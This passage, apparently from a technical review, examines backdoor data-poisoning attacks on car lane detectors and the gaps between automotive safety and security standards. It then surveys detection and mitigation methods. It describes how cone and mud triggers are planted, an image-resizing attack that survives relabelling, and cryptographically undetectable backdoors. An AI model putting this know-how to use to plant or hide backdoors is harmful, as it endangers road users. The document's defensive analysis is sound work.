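Other researchers accept the standard's exclusion of attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a machine-learning pedestrian detector used in emergency braking. It follows the SOTIF process and leaves out all security concerns, on the grounds that SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks". This is a fair reading of the standard's scope, and the paper states the limit openly. A carmaker that did the same would need someone else to consider poisoned data, and a competent attacker would have planned for the tests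 its safety case relied on.

Engineers can at least add the triggers from the published attacks to their lists. A carmaker can now test its lane detector, at very little cost, with mud on the lens and with an upright and a fallen cone beside the boundary. Both tests are worth doing because they would reveal natural weaknesses as well as copies of these attacks. But Han and colleagues point out that attackers can choose other triggers, such as more cones in different poses and places, and an attacker who has read the same papers can avoid the triggers that the test team is likely to try.

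## Security and AI standards that apply to poisoned training data

A SOTIF team that leaves attacks out of its analysis relies on others to consider poisoned training data, perhaps the security team, which works under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155, or the people who prepare the data under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. All three documents give a carmaker some reason to deal with poisoning, but they do much less to ensure that anyone who suspects it tells the engineers who could test the car.

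### A threat analysis of the training set

ISO publishes ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for security engineering, jointly with the engineering association SAE International. Its central method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe its steps, which might produce these results for a lane detector's training set:

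| Step | What the analysts do | Result for the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | List what has value and which of its properties need protection | The images and annotations, whose integrity matters |
| Damage scenarios | Describe how road users could suffer | The car leaves its lane and hits oncoming traffic |
| Threat scenarios | Describe how an asset could lose the property | Someone alters the data so that the model fails at a chosen trigger |
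| Impact | Rate safety, financial, operational and privacy damage from negligible to severe | Severe for safety |
| Attack paths | List the deliberate actions an attacker would need | Edit two cones into some photographs, bend the annotated lines, wait for the release, set out real cones |
| Feasibility | Rate how easy each path is, from very low to high | Depends on the attacker's access |
| Risk value | Combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | Depends on the feasibility |
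| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | For example, pay a second company to check the annotations |

It is less clear that the training set belongs in the analysis. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines an asset as an object that "has value, or contributes to value". *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explicitly includes data among assets. But the ISO/SAE standard applies to the electronics and software of series-production cars, and the training set normally stays on the developer's servers. Under Clause 4, analysts can consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but these are not in the standard's scope.

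An analyst can avoid this problem by starting from the trained model. The model is software in the car, so its integrity clearly needs protection, and poisoning is one attack path that can compromise it. ISO/SAE defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions" and doesn't limit where or when they happen. The poisoned model also fits the definition of a weakness, a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour".

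The analyst has to identify this route without help from the standard. None of its 40 defined terms concerns machine learning or training data, and according to *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, the standard contains no specific guidelines for AI-based systems.

Two general rules come close to covering poisoned training data. Companies must manage any tool that can influence a component's security, which would probably include annotation software but not the annotations themselves. ISO/SAE also recommends protecting work products from unauthorised changes, but "work products" here means the results of security activities, such as the threat analysis. Even if the term included annotations, a dishonest annotator is authorised to change them.

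### Feasibility instead of exposure

Unlike SOTIF engineers, who estimate how often a car will meet the cones, security analysts estimate how hard the attack would be, so they don't give a trigger a lower risk value for being rare.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not require a particular method for rating attack feasibility, but gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed one assigns points for five factors, with lower totals meaning easier attacks. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points below come from the standard's example scale, as reproduced by Breier and Hou, but the level chosen for each attacker is only illustrative.

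| Factor | Employee of the data vendor | Outsider who has to break in | Someone told about the finished trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 |
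| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 40 | 12 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, analysts can use the highest rating. Here the path through the vendor's employee has the highest rating, so the risk value is 5. A carmaker that considered only outsiders would get a value of 2.

The last column describes the situation after the car goes on sale, when the attacker needs only two cones and knowledge of the secret trigger. According to Breier and Hou, evaluators who certify smart cards rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, which matters for a planted trigger because the attacker does the difficult work before the car is sold. If the trigger became public, the total in the last column would fall from 12 to 1.

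Changing one assumption can change these ratings sharply. If the vendor's employee needed up to six months instead of one, the total would rise from 11 to 24 and the feasibility would drop from high to low. Breier and Hou show the same problem with real hardware attacks. One attack, which disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse, received all four ratings, depending on the attacker's assumed knowledge and access. They also cite Greiner and colleagues, who report that the points method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality.

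The simplest of the three methods considers only how the attacker reaches the target. Network access counts as high feasibility and physical access as very low. An analyst would rate the cone attack high if they thought of someone uploading annotations over the internet, but very low if they treated setting out the cones as physical access. If the carmaker also judged the impact to be major instead of severe, the very low rating would give a risk value of 1, which allows the carmaker to skip the ISO/SAE standard's requirements for a security concept, secure development and validation. The security team could then dismiss the cones almost as easily as a SOTIF team could by citing their low exposure rate.

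### Suppliers and back-end data under UN Regulation No. 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but carmakers need approval under UN Regulation No. 155 to sell new types of car in countries that apply the regulation. They must have a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and report on their monitoring at least once a year. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) contains the text with its latest supplement, in force since 10 January 2025.

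These rules apply to a labelling contractor indirectly. The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on "contracted suppliers, service providers" and its own sub-organisations, and a company it pays to annotate images is a service provider. It must also identify supplier-related risks for each type of vehicle. Only carmakers can obtain the approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. They must pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk, for instance through contracts. If a parts supplier provides the lane detector and hires the labelling company itself, the carmaker depends on a contract between those two companies.

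The regulation's Annex 5 lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Four entries come close to the cone attack:

| Entry in the annex | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Staff abuse their access to a back-end server | Describes a dishonest annotator well, but the heading covers servers "related to vehicles in the field" |
| Someone manipulates software before an update | Fits if the poisoned model reaches the car in an update |
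| A supplier's hardware or software is "engineered to enable an attack" | The closest match for a poisoned model |
| Someone manipulates the information a sensor collects | Might cover setting out the cones, although the example is a magnet on a gearbox sensor |

The wording about vehicles in the field applies more easily to training images from customers' cars, because the server that stores them relates to those vehicles. It is harder to apply to photographs that a vendor took before the car existed. The regulation doesn't mention training data or machine learning, but it also requires carmakers to consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't use the list to justify overlooking poisoning.

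To guard against software engineered to enable an attack, carmakers are required to follow best practice in hardware and software development, which gives them little guidance on checking annotations. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is more specific. It covers contractual and technical measures for protecting the integrity of training data from collection to deployment.

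The approval authority checks the carmaker's documents and then tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks that the carmaker has rated high. If the carmaker gives poisoning a low feasibility rating, the authority is therefore less likely to test the measures against it.

### Dataset safety in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with training data more directly than either security document. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems in cars. Clause 11 covers a dataset's requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of the data. At the chipmaker Qualcomm, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) developed a similar framework for perception systems, described in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. It covers the collection, annotation, curation and maintenance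 of data, and the hazards that "dataset insufficiencies" can cause.

False annotations are an insufficiency whether they are deliberate or accidental, so a dataset team could find poisoned images while looking for mistakes. But a dataset could meet a requirement on overall quality and still contain poisoned images. If 99% of the images must have correct annotations, a dataset with the smallest version of the cone attack could pass, because that attack altered only 0.55% of the images.

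ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause or annex on attacks, and its overview of related publications doesn't include ISO/SAE 21434. A dataset team that follows the specification's structure therefore has no obvious point to consider sabotage or call in the security team. The specification also leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the dataset team depends on its safety colleagues to tell it which annotation errors could be dangerous.

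ISO published the specification on 13 December 2024. Documents of this type are valid for three years, and ISO can extend them once for another three, according to *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025). ISO will therefore have to decide on the specification's future by the end of 2027.

UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases, is less relevant to lane centring because it covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* lists its 2022 edition (a third edition followed in 2023) among standards that lack specific guidelines for AI. That seems too harsh, since UL 4600 has a section on machine learning that requires developers to justify their training data. It also requires a security plan for malicious causes, but leaves most of the plan's content to other standards.

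### Security documents in preparation

The next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is unlikely to settle where training data belongs. In December 2025, Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the working group, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years (*Roadmap and development status*, 2025). The group had decided not to change the scope, so external systems will stay outside it. However, the group plans to clarify how the standard relates to such systems and to refer to other standards that cover them, which could help if one of those covers training data.

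A supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, may be useful sooner. Wooderson expected it in early 2026, but Breier and Hou still described it as under publication in October. It introduces "targeted attack feasibility", which is how hard an attack should be once protective measures are in place. A carmaker and a data vendor could use it to agree on how difficult poisoning must be. Auditors may also get new guidance, since a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, which covers the whole supply chain, is in the approval phase.

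### How the teams exchange findings

ISO/SAE 21434 addresses the gap between the teams by requiring companies to identify the disciplines that interact with security and maintain communication channels with them. The notes list IT security, functional safety and privacy, and give the exchange of threat scenarios and hazard information as an example. The list is open-ended but does not include SOTIF, and the example refers to hazards as ISO 26262 defines them. Similarly, the part of ISO 21448 on managing SOTIF work has a section on quality management, systems engineering and functional safety, but none on security.

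The omission can matter even when the security and functional safety teams communicate well. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. One hazard was the function switching on where it shouldn't, for instance because the perception system misjudges the lane markings. The ISO 26262 analysis put this hazard in the lowest class, QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard was rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so the engineers had to evaluate the remaining risk. A security team that received only the ISO 26262 result could easily conclude that the lane detector wasn't worth attacking.

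### Following the cone pair through the company

Suppose that a carmaker follows all these documents, and an employee of its data vendor has poisoned 20 images with the cone pair.

The security team could record the threat months before anyone sees its effect, perhaps as "a supplier alters training data so that the lane detector fails at a secret trigger". This entry would be correct, but it wouldn't name cones as the trigger because the team wouldn't know that. If the entry goes only to the functional safety team, the SOTIF engineers may never see it. Even if they do, it gives them a possible cause for a hazard already on their list, the car leaving its lane, but no scene to test.

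The dataset team is the most likely to see the cones. A reviewer who notices a bend annotated on a straight road will correct the lines and record a labelling error. After three such images, each with one upright and one fallen cone, the reviewer has better evidence of an attack than anyone else in the company. But a reviewer whose job is to correct errors may fix only these three and leave the other 17 poisoned images in the training set.

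The security team's penetration tests would probably miss the cones that trigger the backdoor. In these tests, security experts imitate real attacks to find ways of defeating the security goals. If the goal is to protect the model's integrity, they will probably try to replace the model file in the car. They may find the file well protected, even though the model was already poisoned during training.

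The last chance to detect the poisoning comes if a test car or a customer's car swerves beside the cones. A SOTIF engineer may well fix the swerve by retraining the model on more images of roadworks, without suspecting sabotage or telling the security team.

A carmaker could close many of these gaps by requiring its security team to send every threat scenario about training data to the SOTIF and dataset teams. Those teams would tell the security team whenever several wrong annotations involve the same object, or the car fails beside a particular object, and name the vendor that supplied the images. Such reports would count as "cybersecurity information", the ISO/SAE 21434 term for information whose relevance nobody has yet determined. Companies set the criteria for examining this information, so a carmaker could add "several wrong annotations with an object in common" without waiting for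 a new edition of the standard.

Such a rule would get the reviewer's three images to someone whose job is to look for attacks, but it wouldn't reveal the cones before anyone had seen their effect.

### Separate or joint analysis

Some researchers want to combine the analyses. Abbaspour and colleagues argue for a single evaluation across ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. This would prevent a SOTIF hazard from being overlooked because of a QM rating, but it would combine only the safety standards and leave out security. On the security side, *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) notes recent proposals for threat modelling across several disciplines. Mitsubishi Electric researchers' study of sensor attacks went furthest in practice by matching published attacks to hazards from a safety analysis.

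Putting the safety and security analyses in one document doesn't guarantee that either will use the other's findings. In the side-by-side assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues, a SOTIF engineer who read only the safety half would still miss the poisoned images.

A combined score would also have to merge an exposure rate with a judgement of the attacker's effort, and the effort alone may need more than one number. Breier and Hou cite work by Schröder and Breier on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value can't express that effort.

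The workload is another argument for separate processes. The Mitsubishi Electric study produced 102 attack scenarios for emergency braking alone, and a carmaker would have to repeat the exercise for each function and update it as new attacks appeared. Breier and Hou similarly argue that testing every control unit against every physical attack would cost too much. Security teams also have good reason to restrict who knows about an unfixed vulnerability, which is harder if it appears in a document that every safety engineer uses.

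These are good reasons to keep the two analyses separate, but they don't justify poor communication between the teams. Sending three suspicious images to the security team takes little effort and doesn't require a common risk score. The restriction on sensitive information is a more serious problem, because SOTIF engineers can't test a suspected trigger they don't know about. A carmaker could give the details to a few test engineers, who would set out the cones and report only whether the car stayed in its lane.

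## Ways to find a trigger or limit its harm

A carmaker that doesn't suspect a particular trigger can search its training data or finished model for signs of one. It can also add safeguards that keep the car in its lane when the detector is wrong, whatever the cause. In the published tests on lane detectors, no method both removed a planted trigger and left a usable model. Safeguards are more promising because they don't require finding the trigger, but they are weakest at roadworks, where cones are most common.

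### Who supplied and labelled the images

A provenance record lists who photographed, edited and annotated each image. Once someone has found a poisoned image, they can use the record to find other images from the same people, but the record doesn't reveal a trigger by itself. It helps only with planted triggers, because a natural trigger can come from images that everyone handled honestly.

Repeated labelling can find the poisoned images themselves. A second company annotates a random sample without seeing the original lines, and an engineer looks at every image where the two disagree. If the dataset contains n poisoned images and the sample is a share q of the whole, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about

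(1 − q)ⁿ

The smallest cone attack uses 20 poisoned images. If the company relabels a random 1% of the dataset, it has an 82% chance of missing all of them, and if it relabels 10%, the chance falls to 12%. These chances are the same for a dataset of any size, but a larger one costs more to relabel, since 10% of a million images is 100,000. It would be cheaper to train a lane detector on another vendor's data, run it over the whole dataset and relabel only the images where its lines differ from the annotations.

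Relabelling catches careless mistakes as well as sabotage. It does nothing about a shadow that misleads a model trained on correct annotations.

### Annotations that become wrong later

Han and colleagues also designed a version of the cone attack that survives relabelling. It exploits the way software shrinks each photograph to the model's input size. The attacker starts with a correctly annotated photograph of a right-hand bend without cones and changes it so slightly that a person sees no difference. When the software shrinks the altered photograph, it shows a left-hand bend with the two cones. The annotation still describes a right-hand bend, so the model learns to reverse the bend when the cones are present.

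This attack produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees, about as large as those from visibly wrong annotations. The attacker has to know how the software shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common resizing functions. The researchers tried to undo the changes with median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, but the cones remained. The simplest defence is to check the annotations against images at the size the model receives. Han and colleagues concede that this could expose the attack, though they expect labelling companies to inspect only the originals.

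Software that looks for signs of editing has had mixed results. Liao and colleagues tested three detectors of computer-generated images on poisoned images from CULane. The best caught 59% of the images from the BadLANE mud attack but less than 3% of those from their own attack, DBALD. Such detectors would not help against a vendor who photographed real cones, because those images would not need editing.

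Liao and colleagues also asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to look for anything unusual in poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. Newer models would probably do better, but the question was poor because a cone on a road isn't unusual. Asking whether the annotated lines follow the paint would be more useful, because in most of these images they don't.

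### Training images with unusual influence

Khaddaj and colleagues search for poisoned images by their effect on the model. Their method doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature after training on exactly k such images. The output here is a score for how clearly the model prefers the labelled answer. A feature is strong if one more example changes this score a lot. The assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of images.

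The method has four steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data.
2. Estimate how much each training image affects the models' output on every other image.
3. Search for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, as poisoned images do because they all teach the same link.
4. Remove the images that turn up in these groups most often, usually a tenth of the dataset, and train a new model on the rest.

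Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight poisoned versions of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Before the clean-up, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. Afterwards they correctly classified 83% to 85%, while their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The method failed at first in one of the eight cases. The dataset had so many poisoned images that a model trained on half the data still learned the link fully, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. The cone attack could cause the same failure. In Han and colleagues' tests, the SCNN model's average error was 22.5 degrees with 40 poisoned images and 22.9 with 60, so a random half of a dataset with 100 poisoned images, or about 50, would already bring the error close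 to its limit.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Each experiment required 100,000 trained models, which is feasible for tiny pictures but not for a carmaker's lane detector, and nobody appears to have tried the method on lane detection. In principle it could also find natural triggers, since a planted trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. But removing the images that contain a natural trigger would be the wrong remedy. If all the photographs with cones come from roadworks where the lane shifts left, the carmaker needs to add photographs with cones from other settings.

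Another approach limits the influence of poisoned images without identifying them. Developers divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Twenty poisoned images can affect at most 20 models, so most of a set of 41 models would always be unaffected. For lanes, the system could take the median position of each line. However, each model would be trained on only about 88 of TuSimple's 3,626 images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods significantly reduce accuracy and can guarantee protection only against very few poisoned images. Voting also wouldn't help with a natural trigger, because the misleading coincidence would be in every part of the data.

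### Why many defences need class labels

Developers who have only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose that class for any image. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Another method, STRIP, lays clean images over a suspicious one and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger controls the prediction.

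Han and colleagues couldn't apply Neural Cleanse or STRIP to their attack because a lane detector returns positions, not one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker could shift the lines by any number of pixels. Some lane detectors classify each pixel as line or background, but a shifted lane is not a class in those models either.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method for models with continuous outputs, called DRMGuard. It searches for a way of altering images that makes the model return nearly the same output for all of them. The search minimises

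λ₁ × variance of the outputs + average size of the change + λ₂ × r

where r is small if the altered images produce similar activity inside the model, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If a very small change is enough, DRMGuard classes the model as backdoored.

Du and colleagues tested this detection method on models that estimate where a person is looking or how their head is turned. For each of four attacks on one gaze dataset, it identified all ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Across four datasets, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%. They then added the reconstructed trigger to clean images, kept the correct annotations and retrained the model. This cut the average error on triggered images from 15.90 to 3.29, while ordinary retraining cut it to 4.32.

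DRMGuard assumes that the trigger always produces the same output. This is true of an attack that makes every lane disappear, because the output is then empty on every road, but not of an attack that shifts the lanes, because the position of the false lines depends on the true ones. The search could be adapted to look for a constant difference between the outputs before and after the image is changed, but this version would need testing.

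Trigger reconstruction can also reveal weaknesses in unpoisoned models, as the search for natural backdoors in 56 such models showed. However, the reconstructed pattern may not resemble anything on a road.

### Retraining and pruning lane detectors

Two simpler repairs need neither classes nor a known trigger. Developers can continue training the model on clean data, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. They can also prune it, which means disabling some of its artificial neurons, in the hope of removing those the backdoor uses. Liao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who designed BadLANE, tried both on a LaneATT model poisoned to shift the lanes:

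| Repair | Attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, 25 rounds | BadLANE | 94% → 91% | Not reported |
| Retraining, 50 rounds | BadLANE | 94% → 87% | Not reported |
| Retraining, 50 rounds | DBALD | 74% → 64% | Not reported |
| Pruning 50 of 512 neurons | DBALD | 74% → 74% | Not reported |
| Pruning 400 of 512 neurons | DBALD | 74% → 16% | 74% → 21% |
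| Pruning 100 of 512 neurons | BadLANE | 94% → 84% | 95% → 79% |
| Pruning 200 of 512 neurons | BadLANE | 94% → 7% | 95% → 0% |

Heavy pruning stops the attack only by ruining the model, which can then no longer place lines correctly or where the attacker wants them. Han and colleagues got the same result in 2022 when they pruned an SCNN model and then retrained it.

Retraining leaves most of the backdoor intact, but it does slightly more than is apparent from the raw scores, because even a failed shift attack scores well above zero. If the DBALD scale runs from about 32% to 74%, a score of 64% means roughly three-quarters of the lane points still follow the trigger. For BadLANE, with a scale from 53% to 94%, the share is about four-fifths.

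Training on clean images does not teach the model to respond differently to the trigger, because the trigger does not appear in them. Correctly annotated images of the trigger would do so, but the developers have to know what to photograph. Training on such images also works for natural triggers, as in the LanEvil++ tests.

### A better repair for object detectors

Liao and colleagues note the lack of backdoor detectors made for lane detection, and nobody appears to have published one since. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* covers task-specific defences only for classification and object detection.

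The most relevant recent work is on object detectors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repair a model using a small set of clean images, without knowing the trigger. They compute small changes to the images that make the model miss or misclassify an object, then train the model to give the right answer despite those changes. Such changes tend to exploit the same weakness as the backdoor.

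With 500 clean images from a general collection, the median attack success rate after repair was 16%, compared with 95% for the best older method. With 100 clean images of traffic signs, it was 4%, compared with 65%. The repaired models lost at most a tenth of their accuracy on clean images. But when the trigger was present, the median share of objects they recognised correctly was 68% in the general collection and 86% for traffic signs.

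The method might carry over to attacks that make lanes disappear, because models such as LaneATT give each candidate line a score for whether it exists. It is less suited to attacks that shift lanes, because these cause only position errors, which Dunnett and colleagues deliberately leave out of the search for harmful changes. The method also doesn't deal with attacks that create objects where there are none, the equivalent of a false lane line.

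This kind of training probably wouldn't help with natural triggers, since a related form didn't in the LanEvil tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find in any realistic amount of time if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

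The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model differs from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. A tester who can run both models but not inspect their internals therefore cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The backdoor also survives further training.

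Even inspecting the model's parameters and training data does not reveal the backdoor in the second construction, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple kinds of model. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

In both cases, the attacker trains the model. This matters to a carmaker that buys a finished lane detector from a supplier it can't fully trust. A dishonest annotator doesn't control the training, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. The triggers in their proofs are also tiny, precise changes to the input, which would be hard to create with roadside objects. The proofs therefore don't show that the cone backdoor is undetectable.

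Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can't prove that a model has no backdoor by letting the carmaker test it. They suggest measures that don't depend on detection, such as requiring proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, or adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. Adding noise works only if the carmaker knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are, and enough noise to hide two traffic cones would probably hide the lane lines too.

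Some defences change the image before it reaches the detector, but this can create weaknesses. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes an attack that exploits shadow removal. The removal step leaves bright patches that the detector mistakes for lane markings. The paper reports that defences that change the image gave only limited protection.

### Comparing the lines with a map

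A car that knows its position precisely can check the detected lines against a map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents such a check for self-driving vehicles, called LD³. It was designed to use lane detection to reveal when an attacker's false satellite signals have made the car's estimated position wrong. The same comparison can also reveal a false lane, because a disagreement shows only that either the estimated position or the detected lines are wrong.

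When the two disagree, LD³ stops the car in its lane. While the car slows down, it combines both sources and gives less weight to the one that would move the car sideways more aggressively. On recordings from real vehicles, it detected every satellite attack before the car reached the lane boundary and raised no false alarms. Shen and colleagues also tested it against an existing attack on the lane detector, and the car still stopped safely.

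LD³ is good evidence for cross-checks in general, but most cars with lane centring couldn't use it because it needs a detailed map and a position accurate to a few centimetres. Self-driving vehicles get that position by combining satellite signals with lidar and motion sensors. LD³ also fails if both sources it compares are wrong in the same way.

A map is a better check against some triggers than others. A map made last month still shows the true lane if someone sets out cones tonight. But a map built from the fleet's own lane detectors may contain the same error as the detector if a fence casts a misleading shadow every afternoon. Maps are also often out of date at roadworks, so the system has to tolerate disagreement between the map and the lane detector there, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance when placing the cones.

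Other sensors can limit some of the harm from a trigger. A lidar or radar that measures the distance to a kerb or barrier doesn't depend on the camera images or their annotations. A second camera-based lane detector is a weaker check, because it may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Vanished lanes and gradual shifts

How well a cross-check works depends on the kind of error. The table shows which errors each check would probably catch:

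| Check | All lines vanish | Lines jump sideways | Lines drift slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | Yes | No | No |
| Lane width and curvature | Yes | No, if all lines move together | No |
| Comparison with the previous frame | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance to a kerb or barrier | Not needed | Yes, where there is one | Yes, once the drift is large enough |
| Position on an accurate map | Not needed | Yes | Yes, once the drift is large enough |

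The published shift attacks would probably make the predicted lane lines jump suddenly when the trigger takes effect, which comparing frames could catch. But an attacker could train the model to shift the lines further as the trigger grows in the image, so that the error builds up as the car approaches.

Suppose the detected lane lines drift by 2 centimetres per frame at 20 frames a second. Each step is too small to stand out from ordinary noise, but the drift adds up to 0.4 metres a second. If the car follows the lines closely, it uses up its 0.9-metre margin in 2.25 seconds. A map check that reacts to a difference of 0.3 metres would raise an alarm after 0.75 seconds. The remaining 1.5 seconds is probably too short for an inattentive driver to react, but long enough for the car to correct itself if it has another position estimate to steer by.

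In a narrow, 2.6-metre lane at roadworks, the margin would be only 0.4 metres, and the alarm would come a quarter of a second before the car reached the marking. A lower threshold would give more time but also more false alarms. The check doesn't have to catch a permanent shift of 0.2 metres, because the car would still be in its lane.

The car's own motion is a poor substitute for a map when checking a detected lane line. Once the car follows a false line, its motion sensors record the same turn as the line, so the two agree. Shen and colleagues adapted a check designed for small robots, which predicts the vehicle's motion from its control commands, and found that it performed close to random guessing at detecting attacks on cars' satellite positioning.

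### Recognising doubtful scenes

A monitor can also try to predict from a single frame whether the lane detector is wrong. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared several monitors for LaneSegNet, a model that draws a map of nearby lanes. A frame counted as a failure if the average error of its matched lanes exceeded 0.5 metres. The score in the table is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

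| What the monitor uses | Score |
|---|---|
| How unfamiliar the scene is, judged from activity inside the model | 0.729 |
| Internal activity, after training on known failures | 0.780 |
| The predicted lanes only, after training on known failures | 0.825 |

Giving the monitor the model's internal activity as well as its predicted lanes did not clearly improve it. The best monitor was too crude to be used to stop a car, since it flagged a third of all frames, and the frames it accepted still had an average error of 0.43 metres. Even a monitor with one false alarm in 10,000 frames would raise about seven an hour at 20 frames a second, unless several frames in a row had to be flagged before it raised an alarm.

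An unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous, so the monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, 2025) predicts the vehicle's path and checks whether it would break a safety rule, for example by hitting an obstacle. For lane keeping, this works only if the monitor has the lane's true position.

Advani and colleagues didn't test planted triggers, which would probably be harder to detect than natural ones. Their most successful monitor uses properties such as confidence, curvature and consistent lane width, and a planted trigger can shift the detected lane without changing any of these. A monitor trained on the same poisoned images as the detector would also treat scenes with the two cones as safe.

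### What the car does after an alarm

A safe fallback works for both natural and planted triggers, as long as something activates it. In a Level 2 car, the fallback is usually to warn the driver and hand over the steering. A self-driving car has no driver to take over, so Shen and colleagues chose to stop the car in its lane because this gives the attacker the least time to push it sideways. But on a motorway, frequent false alarms would make stopping in the lane dangerous.

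The car may also be able to continue with reduced functions. The monitor in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates how well the vehicle can still perform particular manoeuvres, such as following the road or stopping. In one simulated case, the position estimate became less certain, as might happen when buildings block satellite signals. Like a confidence threshold, such a monitor would miss a false lane line detected with high confidence unless an independent source contradicted it.

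For a basic lane-centring system without a detailed map, the most practical combination is probably a frame-to-frame check for sudden jumps and a separate sensor for road edges. The system would warn the driver when either conflicts with the detected lines. This would catch vanished lanes and many sudden shifts from either kind of trigger. The driver would still have to notice a slow drift towards an oncoming lane where no kerb or barrier separates the lanes.
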